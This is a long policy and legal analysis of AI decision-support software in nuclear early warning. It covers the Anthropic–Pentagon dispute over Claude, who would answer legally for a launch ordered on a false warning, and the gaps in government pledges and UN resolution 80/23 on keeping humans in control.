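Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was supplying the American military with software for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyberwarfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, says Anthropic's contracts prohibited use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days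 later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

The quarrel did involve a nuclear scenario, although it was about defence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a defence official said that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. By the official's account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence.

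The accounts also differ on the date and the weapon. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, puts the exchange in early December instead of January and describes hypersonic missiles instead of an intercontinental one. He also reports Anthropic's statement that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. SecurityWeek reports that Michael later used a similar example on a podcast, in which there were 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile.

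In none of these accounts does either side propose that Claude should decide on a nuclear launch. A senior defence official told the Washington Post, in an article the Inquirer carried, that policy still required a human in the loop for every decision on nuclear use. Both sides were arguing about who controls the weapon. The software in the false-warning case influences that person by summarising a warning for a president. It is neither an autonomous weapon nor domestic surveillance, so Anthropic's two limits, as reported, wouldn't have excluded it, and the Pentagon's terms would have allowed it too.

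The Pentagon held that a supplier shouldn't have a say in military operations. "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms," its spokesman Sean Parnell wrote, as Fortune (2026) reported. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argues that commanders face too much uncertainty if a company whose software they depend on reserves control over lawful uses. Amodei held that current AI systems aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that his company shouldn't supply them for that purpose.

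Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply at different times. Nobody should have to call a software company at minute 12. But a contractual limit takes effect years earlier, when the developer may know more than the buyer about how the model fails. Albergotti also cites an argument in the legal publication Lawfare that Congress should set the rules, rather than either side.

Federal courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside a parallel designation of the company, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record justifying its actions as "slim". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate challenge. The court found the exclusion lawful under a 2018 act on the security of government supply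 chains, according to Morse (2026) in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, and Morse expected the full court to take it.

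Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying at the hearing that the model is "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao as calling it a "fundamental black box". Matthias thought that unpredictability would excuse the people who build and operate a machine, but the judges suggested that, together with the government's distrust of the supplier, it could justify excluding the company. Unpredictability alone, though, would count just as much against a replacement model from a more compliant company.

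The dispute also affects who should answer for a mistaken launch. If the Pentagon insists on deciding every lawful use, it takes on more responsibility for choosing a use the model can't handle. The developer would still have a duty to be honest about where the model fails. But other companies have seen what happened to a supplier that objected, and some may become less willing to volunteer that their model isn't reliable enough for a job. The integrator, the testers and the president would then know less about the model.

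## What the law can and cannot assign after a mistaken launch

If the president in the false-warning case ordered a launch, four bodies of law would apply: the rules on when a state is responsible for breaking international law, the law of armed conflict, international criminal law, and American domestic law. Their drafters rarely had software in mind. Under these laws, it is fairly easy to hold the United States responsible for the launch, but very hard to hold any particular American responsible.

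### The United States as the responsible party

The basic text on states is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, whose legal experts are elected by the UN General Assembly. The Assembly only took note of the articles, so they aren't a treaty, but lawyers generally accept that they reflect customary law, which binds states without their signature. Under Article 4, whatever a state's organs do counts as the state's own act, and under Article 7 this holds even if they exceed their authority. The president, the head of Strategic Command and the warning officer are all organs of the United States, so the launch is an American act whatever advice they got from software.

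A state is responsible only if its act also breaches an obligation. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force but preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". If a state launches because of a false warning, no attack has occurred, so the exception, read literally, doesn't apply, even if everyone involved was careful.

The Commission's articles list several excuses, such as consent and force majeure, but not honest mistake. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, which concerned American attacks on Iranian platforms in the Gulf, the International Court of Justice held that the requirement of necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective" and leaves the state no discretion.

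State practice points the other way. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible if the ship's crew had mistakenly believed they were under attack. Several other governments, including Britain and France, seemed to agree. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families without admitting liability. Marko Milanovic, whose survey of the question is cited in CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, has tentatively concluded that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake might excuse an on-the-spot defensive reaction. The rule for civilian aircraft may be stricter, though. Opinio Juris' *Aerial Incident of 25 December 2024* (2026), on Russia's responsibility for a more recent airliner disaster, treats any use of force against a civilian aircraft as a breach on its face. No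 court has decided how either approach would apply to a nuclear launch.

Suppose that a reasonable mistake does excuse a state. The president's belief was honest, and being told that two independent systems agreed was a good reason to hold it. But the defendant is the United States, and other people working for it knew more. If the integrator was an official, or had told one about the shared model, the government knew something that would have made the president less confident. Its failure to test both sensors together also matters, because under the articles an omission counts as conduct.

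The law is unclear on whether to pool what different officials know. There is a good argument for pooling this knowledge, because otherwise a government could make its mistakes more excusable by keeping its leader ignorant. If judges accepted that argument, state responsibility would avoid the problem of many hands.

Another weakness in the claim of self-defence is that the president could have waited, since the submarines could still retaliate. The classic formula comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote it after the British raid on the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. It requires a need for self-defence that leaves "no choice of means" and no moment for deliberation. A lawyer for the United States would reply that waiting put the silo-based missiles and the command network at risk. That is a serious argument, but launching to preserve weapons is harder to justify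 than launching to preserve the country.

The government might instead plead force majeure, an excuse examined in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023). Article 23 covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to comply. A software fault fits this poorly because the president could have chosen not to launch, and because the excuse isn't available to a state that helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. The plea would be somewhat stronger if an enemy had secretly poisoned the training data, although planners have known about that danger for years.

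If these defences failed, the United States would owe full reparation. Russia would struggle to obtain a judgment, because the International Court of Justice needs the consent of both states, and neither accepts its jurisdiction in general. It's also unclear what reparation for a nuclear attack would consist of.

### A lawful target and a false alarm

The law of armed conflict would apply as soon as the missiles were launched, but most of its rules concern the target. An attacker must distinguish military objectives from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and take feasible precautions. A Russian missile silo is a military objective whether or not Russia has fired anything. A strike on it could therefore satisfy the rule on targets even if it responded to an attack that had not happened.

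The false warning matters more to proportionality. A president who believes Russia is carrying out a massive attack will expect a huge military advantage from destroying its remaining missiles, and can weigh that advantage against a huge number of civilian deaths. Lawyers usually judge such decisions by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. So an error in the warning software can make an attack look proportionate when its real military advantage was close to nothing.

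Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party can't excuse a failure to take precautions by pointing to time pressure that it deliberately created. A government can't control missile flight times, but it does choose whether to keep the option to launch under attack, so on this view it at least partly created the seven-minute deadline. Defenders of the option would say that the enemy's missiles made it necessary, and the law on this point is unsettled.

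It is also unclear how far the law lets a commander rely on software. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report comparing autonomous weapons with decision-support systems (SIPRI, 2025) finds broad agreement that humans may use automated tools in making legal judgements, but not without limit. Debates about autonomous weapons have focused on whether people can foresee and control what a machine will do after they activate it, which hardly applies to a system that only advises. For an advisory system, the question is whether a person who receives a probability still makes the judgement that the law requires, or merely approves the software's. SIPRI warns that in the worst case, such a system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon. Even then, legal responsibility can't pass from humans to the machine.

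### Whether lawyers would review the software

A fault like the shared model is much easier to find years before a war than after one. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to check whether any new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The question is whether warning software falls under this rule.

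Autonomous weapons clearly need legal review under Article 36. SIPRI finds it less clear whether decision-support systems do, and reports the International Committee of the Red Cross's view that they need review if they are built into a weapon platform or influence how forces use weapons. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reaches a similar conclusion from the definition of a *means of warfare*, which he takes to be equipment that isn't a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. He concludes that the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel, which propose people and buildings as targets in Gaza, meet this definition even though humans make the final decisions. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not meet it.

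The software that ranks strike options in the false-warning case is much like the Israeli systems, so it would probably need a review. The warning software is harder to classify because it helps the president decide whether to fire, not where to aim. Exempting it as a defensive sensor would be possible but strange, because the country might launch in response to its warnings, which gives it a more direct effect on the use of offensive forces than most equipment has.

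But the United States, the country in this case, has a narrower rule. It never joined the Protocol and conducts reviews as a matter of policy. According to Buchan, it reviews only weapons and weapon systems, not means of warfare in general. He cites a 1979 Army definition that limits a weapon system to the weapon and components "having a direct injuring or damaging effect". Software that processes satellite data a thousand miles from any missile wouldn't meet that definition. Israel, India and Pakistan haven't joined the Protocol either. Britain and France have, but both declared on joining that its new rules apply only to conventional weapons.

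A state that accepts the duty may not fulfil it. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries conduct reviews. They usually do so in secret, so outsiders cannot easily judge how rigorous the reviews are.

AI makes the reviewers' work harder. If a neural network passes every test but no one can explain why, its compliance with the law could be, in Buchan's words, "more luck than judgement". Software also changes after lawyers have reviewed it. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change to what a system does, while some states and scholars favour reviewing AI continuously. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looks to cyber weapons, which also evolve in use, for guidance on when to repeat a review.

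Suppose the lawyers had approved the satellite and radar software separately, and the integrator later routed the radar data through the satellite model. This would turn two independent checks into something closer to one, even though it would add no explosive power and might add no new screens. The change seems material to a nuclear decision, but a reviewer would consider it only if they knew about it and saw the reliability of a warning as a legal matter instead of an engineering one.

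### What the World Court said about nuclear weapons

In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised the UN General Assembly on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Its opinion isn't binding, but it remains the most authoritative statement on the subject. The judges agreed unanimously that any use must comply with the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict. They split seven to seven on the opinion's most famous paragraph, which passed on the president's casting vote. In it, the Court concluded that using nuclear weapons would "generally" violate the law of armed conflict, but that it couldn't decide whether use would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake.

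The president in the false-warning case wrongly believes the country is in that circumstance. The judges didn't explain whether the exception they left open depends on the facts or on what a leader reasonably believes. If it depends on the facts, the launch falls under the general rule and is very probably unlawful. If reasonable belief is enough, the legality of a nuclear strike could depend on the quality of a sensor's software. The Court had no reason to consider this in 1996, and no later ruling has settled it.

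### Why a criminal court would struggle

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, normally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. Under Article 30 (reproduced in HSE University teaching slides, 2020), people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Judges at the Court have read those words as requiring virtual certainty. Carelessness isn't enough and, on the usual view, neither is knowingly taking a risk.

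Intent is easiest to prove against the president, who meant to launch and knew that many civilians would die. But the president's mistaken belief that Russia had attacked would help the defence. To convict the president of launching a disproportionate attack, prosecutors would have to show that the president knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and the president expected that advantage to be enormous. Reliance on a machine can therefore defeat the charge even when it is clear who gave the order.

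A mistake about the target itself would be an even better defence. In January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, apparently mistaking it for a cruise missile. Just Security's *Iran Plane Downing Likely a Violation of International Humanitarian Law* argues that Iran probably broke the law of armed conflict but that the shooting wasn't a war crime, because nobody knowingly attacked civilians. If software labelled a Russian city district as a missile base, the officers who relied on it could raise much the same defence.

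State responsibility and criminal law treat such mistakes differently. A state that pleads mistake probably has to show that the mistake was reasonable. According to the HSE University slides, an honest mistake can be a defence to crimes that require at least recklessness, even if it was unreasonable, because the test is what the defendant actually believed. A president who never asked about the warning system might therefore weaken the country's legal position while strengthening their own defence.

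The people who built the system would be harder for the Court to convict. An integrator who knew about the shared fault took a terrible risk, but a double false alarm once in 10,000 assessments falls far short of making nuclear war virtually certain. The developer may have known even less, and would be harder still to convict.

Article 28, on command responsibility, covers negligence by military commanders, but it applies only when subordinates commit a crime. Commanders are liable if they should have known that their forces were committing crimes, or were about to, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The test for civilian superiors is stricter, and prosecutors must show that they knew or consciously disregarded clear information. Software isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime, and launch crews may not have committed one either if they honestly believed they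 were carrying out a lawful order. Even a general who ignored warnings about the software may therefore not be liable under Article 28.

Most of these arguments would never come before the Court. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Britain and France are members. The United States, Russia and Israel signed the treaty but later announced that they wouldn't join, and China, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. When France joined, it declared that the article on war crimes concerns only conventional weapons. The Court can try citizens of non-members for war crimes on a member's territory, but an American strike on Russia involves two non-members. Either country could veto a Security Council referral. Someone might make the novel argument that radioactive fallout on a neighbouring member gives the Court jurisdiction. That argument would not work for the crime of aggression, because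 the statute excludes citizens of non-members.

### The president and the officers under American law

American courts have the jurisdiction international ones lack, but they offer little chance of holding a president liable. Schmidt, in *Immunity After Trump*, identifies three layers of protection that the Supreme Court has built up. Courts generally can't issue an injunction against a president over official duties, nobody can sue a president for damages over official acts, and since *Trump v. United States* in 2024, presidents have had broad immunity from criminal prosecution. Delahunty and Yoo (2024), in *The Presidential Immunity Decision*, summarise the central holding of that case as absolute immunity for acts within a president's core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts.

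A launch order is an official act. Whether it falls within the core powers that carry absolute immunity is less certain, since the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief but gives Congress the power to declare war. The distinction might matter little in practice, because even without absolute immunity, a prosecutor would have to overcome the presumption of immunity and then prove criminal intent against someone who believed that missiles were on their way. The Hill's *Supreme Court immunity ruling raises questions about military orders* mainly concerns presidents who give clearly illegal orders. Criminal law already blocks conviction for an honest mistake, and immunity only adds a second barrier. If enough members of Congress survived, they could still impeach the president.

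Officers must refuse unlawful orders. Presidential immunity doesn't expressly cover those who carry out an order, and no court has yet extended it to them, so their lawyers can't rely on it. Squires warns in *Writing a Rule for the Aegis* that courts might extend it, because earlier protections for presidents have tended to spread to other officials. Subordinates would then lose one of their last reasons to hesitate.

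In 2026, even teaching this duty became a matter for the courts. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, had joined other Democratic lawmakers in a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called his statements "seditious", moved to censure him and announced a review that could have cut his rank and pension. A federal judge blocked the punishment on 12 February, Michigan Public (2026) reported. In the *Kelly v Hegseth Goodlander et al amicus brief* (2026), members of Congress who oversee the armed forces told the appeals court that they had faced retribution for giving the same reminder. At the hearing in May, one judge asked whether every cadet at the naval academy at Annapolis learns about the duty, according to Law & Crime. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* (2026) described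 the panel as likely to side with Kelly.

Nobody in the case appeared to dispute that officers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders. That duty would matter a great deal if a president ordered an obviously criminal strike when there was no sign of an attack. But after a false warning, the order looks lawful to everyone who receives it, because the sensors report an attack, military lawyers approved the plan long ago, and the codes match. An officer who refused would be right about the facts but unable to prove it, and would probably face a court martial.

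### Suing the supplier

That leaves the companies. In *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a father sued the manufacturer after his son, a Marine pilot, drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outward. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a military supplier has a defence against such suits if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about but the government did not.

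Lower courts later protected contractors in war zones far more widely, until the U.S. Supreme Court ended that in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A Taliban operative working for a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan had built a bomb and killed five people, and the Army blamed the contractor's lax supervision. The justices voted six to three to let a wounded soldier's claim proceed, because the government's protection doesn't cover contractor conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorised. They also repeated that *Boyle* generally gives no protection for a stock product, or where the specifications don't address the defect.

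Suppose that Americans who survive a Russian counterstrike sue over the warning software. The outcome would depend heavily on what the contract specified.

| What happened before the launch | Likely position of the supplier |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon approved one model for both sensors after the integrator explained the danger | Protected |
| The Pentagon asked for a combined picture and left the design to the integrator | Open to suit |
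| The developer sold its standard commercial model | Generally open to suit |
| The integrator knew of the shared fault and kept quiet | Open to suit |

A supplier that can be sued is still far from certain to lose. It would argue that the president's order caused the war, and that order is clearly the government's own conduct. The dissenting justices in *Hencely* objected that such lawsuits would expose sensitive military documents and put combat decisions before a jury. That objection is far stronger for nuclear warning, and a judge might well dismiss the case to protect state secrets. Congress could also change the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress has already legislated to block suits against contractors over atomic weapons tests.

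The *Boyle* defence protects suppliers that disclose the dangers they know about, so an integrator has a financial reason to disclose the shared model in writing. But the defence also gives developers less reason to look for dangers, because they don't have to disclose what they never found. Companies also have limited reason to fear damages for a nuclear war, since they can't lose more than they own. Under a 1958 law, the government can agree to indemnify defence contractors for unusually hazardous or nuclear risks.

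### Whether state responsibility is enough

Some lawyers think claims of a responsibility gap are overstated. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* argues that a state always remains responsible for the weapons it deploys, because a commander has to authorise their use. The paper argues that the real difficulty is the law's unclear treatment of mistakes, a problem much older than AI. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin considers state responsibility a relatively neglected part of the debate.

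They are right on the narrow legal point that the false-warning case leaves no gap in state responsibility. The launch is an act of the United States, which can't shift legal responsibility to software. Whether the act was also wrongful depends on the law of mistaken self-defence, which would be just as unsettled if a faulty radio had caused the alarm. Moral and legal responsibility gaps need separate treatment because a state can owe reparations for something no individual deserves blame for.

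Critics usually object that state responsibility comes after the catastrophe, which is hard to dispute. They also object that it deters nobody because taxpayers pay, but no legal penalty would deter a president who sincerely believes that warheads are ten minutes away. Such a president expects either to be proved right or to die. Harsher criminal law for leaders might prevent a deliberate first strike, but it would do very little to prevent a mistaken one.

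Legal pressure falls mostly on the wrong people or at the wrong time. The law could usefully influence the integrator, the testers and the officials who approve the system, because they have years to act and are not making decisions under threat of a missile attack. State responsibility reaches them only indirectly, if a government fears legal trouble enough to make its own staff careful. Criminal law barely reaches them. Lawsuits can reach the private firms among them, subject to all the obstacles above.

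### Answering for the system before anyone uses it

Officials can be held accountable before any harm occurs. An official who must explain a warning system to a reviewer, and can't deploy it without the reviewer's consent, is fully accountable, and a bad answer at that stage leads to a delay rather than a war. In the United States, this can happen mainly during legal review, the tests that certify a system for service, and congressional oversight.

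Lawyers might never see the shared model, because the software isn't a weapon. The testers would see the software but might check each sensor separately and miss that the sensors share a model. Human Rights Watch also points out that formal methods and simulations can assess AI systems only in part. It concludes that a military can't comply with the law if it fields a system without understanding its behaviour well enough. A neural network in a nuclear warning system might never meet that standard.

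Legislators have the broadest powers because they can question anyone and withhold funding. But they know the least about the details and depend on the executive branch to tell them what to ask about. A committee could find the fault in the false-warning case by asking whether the satellite and radar data pass through any of the same software. No treaty or statute discussed here requires anyone to ask this, and the committee would have to do so in a classified hearing, years before the alarm, with a witness who knew the answer.

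## What governments have promised about human control and what they left open

Governments have promised that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons, but they have not required anyone to check whether warning sensors share software. Nearly all of these promises are political statements, so a state that broke one would be embarrassed but could not be taken to court. The promises are worded similarly but cover different parts of the process.

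In the false-warning case, the president decides to launch, so the United States would have kept a promise that a human will always decide. To help in that case, a promise would also have to cover the warning and the advice that reach the president by minute 10.

### The three Western powers

The Biden administration's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* commits the United States, on paper, to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. That same year, the United States, Britain and France used almost the same words in a joint statement for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but promised "human control and involvement" instead of a human in the loop.

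On 31 October 2025, France, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated the promise of human control in a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) and called it a long-standing commitment. The Biden administration first wrote the promise, and Donald Trump's diplomats reaffirmed it even though they had dropped many other Biden-era positions at the UN.

The strength of the promise depends on which actions count as "critical to informing" a decision. On a strict reading, a person would have to approve every step at which a computer discards a signal as clutter. Nobody can mean that, because the BMEWS radars already filtered signals automatically in the 1960s. On a loose reading, an officer only has to look at the result. The United States would then have kept this promise too in the false-warning case, because the warning officer looks at the screen and reports a confidence level by minute 4.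 Other useful readings fall between these two, such as a rule that officers must be able to see each sensor's own data, but the three governments haven't said publicly which reading they follow.

Congress has put a narrower version into law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 made it American policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use, or the validation of messages from commanders. These steps come after minute 17, when officers format the order and crews turn their keys. The act's wording doesn't clearly cover software whose output persuaded the president to give the order. The provision is also a statement of policy, with no penalty for ignoring it.

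### Washington and Beijing

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China publishes very little about its nuclear command system, so even one sentence was an advance. But the sentence covers only the decision itself and omits the word "informing", which makes the Western formula broader.

Two summits in the autumn of 2026, during Trump's presidency, produced more talk about AI and less about nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September, he said of AI in general that both countries should ensure it is "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to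 speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a follow-up in November. A working channel could let one side ask the other about a strange event while it is happening, which a pledge can't do. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also prize AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

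Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in three ways, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI):

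- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major actions. A nuclear launch is clearly a major action, but a satellite warning or a ranked list of options might not be. "Involved" is weaker than "control", since someone who presses a button after 20 seconds is involved but may have little control. Taken literally, the first version means that the machine makes the decision and a human takes part, which reverses the usual American formula. The finance minister's remarks are the most detailed public account of what the leaders agreed, but he made them in a television interview, so it would be unfair to give them too much weight.

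China doesn't appear to have confirmed Bessent's wording. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to deal with AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's account, but it describes a request rather than an agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. If Bessent's version is complete, the 2026 understanding is broader than the 2024 one because it covers conventional war, but looser about nuclear weapons, which he didn't mention.

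### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

The widest text comes from the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on such matters don't bind its members. Mexico began consultations on a draft in July 2025. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

In the first three of the preamble's nine paragraphs, the Assembly places the subject within nuclear disarmament. It states that only eliminating nuclear weapons would guarantee that nobody uses them, and that reducing risks in the meantime is no substitute. In the fourth, it notes that states are putting AI into weapons and into "systems that support military operations", which would include decision-support systems.

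The fifth paragraph comes closest to the false-warning case. In it, the Assembly worries that AI-driven decision-making could reduce human control and bring "induced distortions in decision-making environments and shortened action and response windows". That means the leader might have a false picture of events and less time to correct it.

The sixth paragraph lists the technical limits of AI, including malfunction, intrusion and hallucination. It also lists "automation biases", but describes them as affecting training data and the design of algorithms, when automation bias is a tendency in people. The error has some importance because the rest of the resolution does not address how officers are likely to treat a machine's advice. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on this paragraph, objecting that the wording mixed general digital risks with ones specific to AI and might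 imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

The seventh and eighth paragraphs take note of the American–Chinese affirmation of 2024 and of the French and British promise on "informing and executing", and urge other states to make similar declarations. The ninth discusses the benefits of AI only for disarmament, where it might help verify that states are keeping their commitments. The word "accountability" appears only in this paragraph, where it refers to accountability for disarmament.

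Four operative paragraphs follow.

In the first, the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not these contain AI. That covers sensors and networks as well as the launch decision. But the drafters defined neither "control" nor "oversight". The system in the false-warning case has a human at every stage, so its owners could say that it complies.

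The second is the most practical. The Assembly urges "nuclear-weapon States" to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and stating that their systems won't "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. A government that took "operationalizing" seriously would have to spell out what its officers do at each step. However, governments could avoid this, because they are asked to inform other countries only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". The term "nuclear-weapon States" is also a problem. In the NPT it means the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could argue that the Assembly wasn't addressing them.

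It is also unclear what it would mean for a system to "initiate" a decision. If software misreads satellite data, the resulting alert can start a sequence that ends with a president choosing from a list of options. Most people would say that the president initiated the decision, but the president would have had nothing to decide if the software had read the data correctly.

In the third paragraph, the Assembly stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be developed in existing disarmament bodies and meetings of treaty members, but it names no specific body and sets no deadline. Mexico had assured delegates that the draft created no new mechanism and cost nothing, which probably won it votes. Switzerland thought the text should have been more concrete about the follow-up, and Egypt regretted how much of the draft's original ambition Mexico had given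 up to seek agreement.

The fourth paragraph put the subject on the provisional agenda for the session that opened in September 2026. This small step gives Mexico or any other state a regular occasion to propose a stronger text.

### Why no nuclear-armed state voted for it

The vote in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, was 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the eight as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. The Central African Republic joined them in the final vote. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

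France, Britain and the United States said they opposed the resolution because the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. That criticism is fair, since the only benefits in the preamble concern disarmament, and it does not mention software that might cut false alarms. But adding a sentence about benefits would not have changed the demand for human control in the first paragraph, and in their next sentence the three governments repeated a promise that is nearly as broad. So they seem to object less to human control than to having the Assembly demand it. Analysts at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, similarly suggested in January 2026 that nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution because even a non-binding text can create expectations about how they should behave.

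Russia gave the fullest explanation, in a speech recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate called it counterproductive to separate the nuclear uses of AI from the wider question of strategic stability, and said nuclear-armed states should be the main ones to discuss it. He also called the draft premature, arguing that countries have no shared definition of AI or of human control and that any declaration would therefore be speculative and open to different interpretations.

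The complaint about definitions is fair, since specialists disagree on whether AI entered nuclear warning in the 1970s or hasn't entered it yet. But it is an odd reason for voting no, because the third operative paragraph is a call for states to work out common understandings. Russia could have abstained, as India did while making much the same complaint. Russia isn't a party to any of the other pledges described here.

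India's delegate told the committee that his country's position was that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). This is a national pledge of sorts, and like the American–Chinese one, it covers only the decision. The delegate also said that AI might improve nuclear command systems and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

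RSIS gives a second-hand account of China's and Pakistan's reasoning, and describes China's as close to that of the Western powers. According to RSIS, Pakistan argued that the draft dealt only with command systems and missed other dangers involving AI and nuclear weapons. It also said that the drafters had overlooked how much nuclear-armed states differ in how they run these systems and what they disclose. North Korea and Israel both spoke on 30 October to explain their positions on other nuclear drafts, but neither mentioned this one. North Korea's delegate used the time to defend his country's right to have nuclear weapons.

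Some governments without nuclear weapons had doubts too. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Australia, another American ally, had the same reservation but voted yes.

### The texts side by side

| Text | Covers the information behind the decision? | Defines control? | Can other states verify it? | Names anyone who must answer for faulty advice? |
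|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes, through "informing" | No | No | No |
| French, British and American statement, 2022 and 2025 | Yes, through "informing" | No | No | No |
| US–China affirmation, 2024 | No, only the decision to use | No | No | No |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | Not clearly; mainly the steps after the president decides | Partly, as "positive human actions" | No, though Congress can question officials | No |
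| India's statement, 2025 | No, only the decision to use | No | No | No |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes, the whole command system | No | No, but states may report voluntarily | No |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | No nuclear pledge; a channel for AI incidents | No | Each side can test the channel by using it | No |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Unclear | No, only "involved" | No | No |

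Meaningful human control requires time, information, understanding and authority. All the nuclear pledges in the table protect the human's authority in some way. The resolution and the pledges that mention "informing" also address information, though only loosely. None of them guarantees the president more time, or an adviser who understands how the warning software can fail.

Pledges of human control are difficult to verify for reasons beyond politics. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count warheads, but neither method works on software, which engineers can also replace overnight. A government that let foreign inspectors examine its warning system would also show them how to deceive it. The pledges are therefore much less useful for reassuring an enemy than for guiding a state's own staff. A Russian general cannot know whether American officers really can overrule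 their software, and he may well plan on the assumption that they can't.

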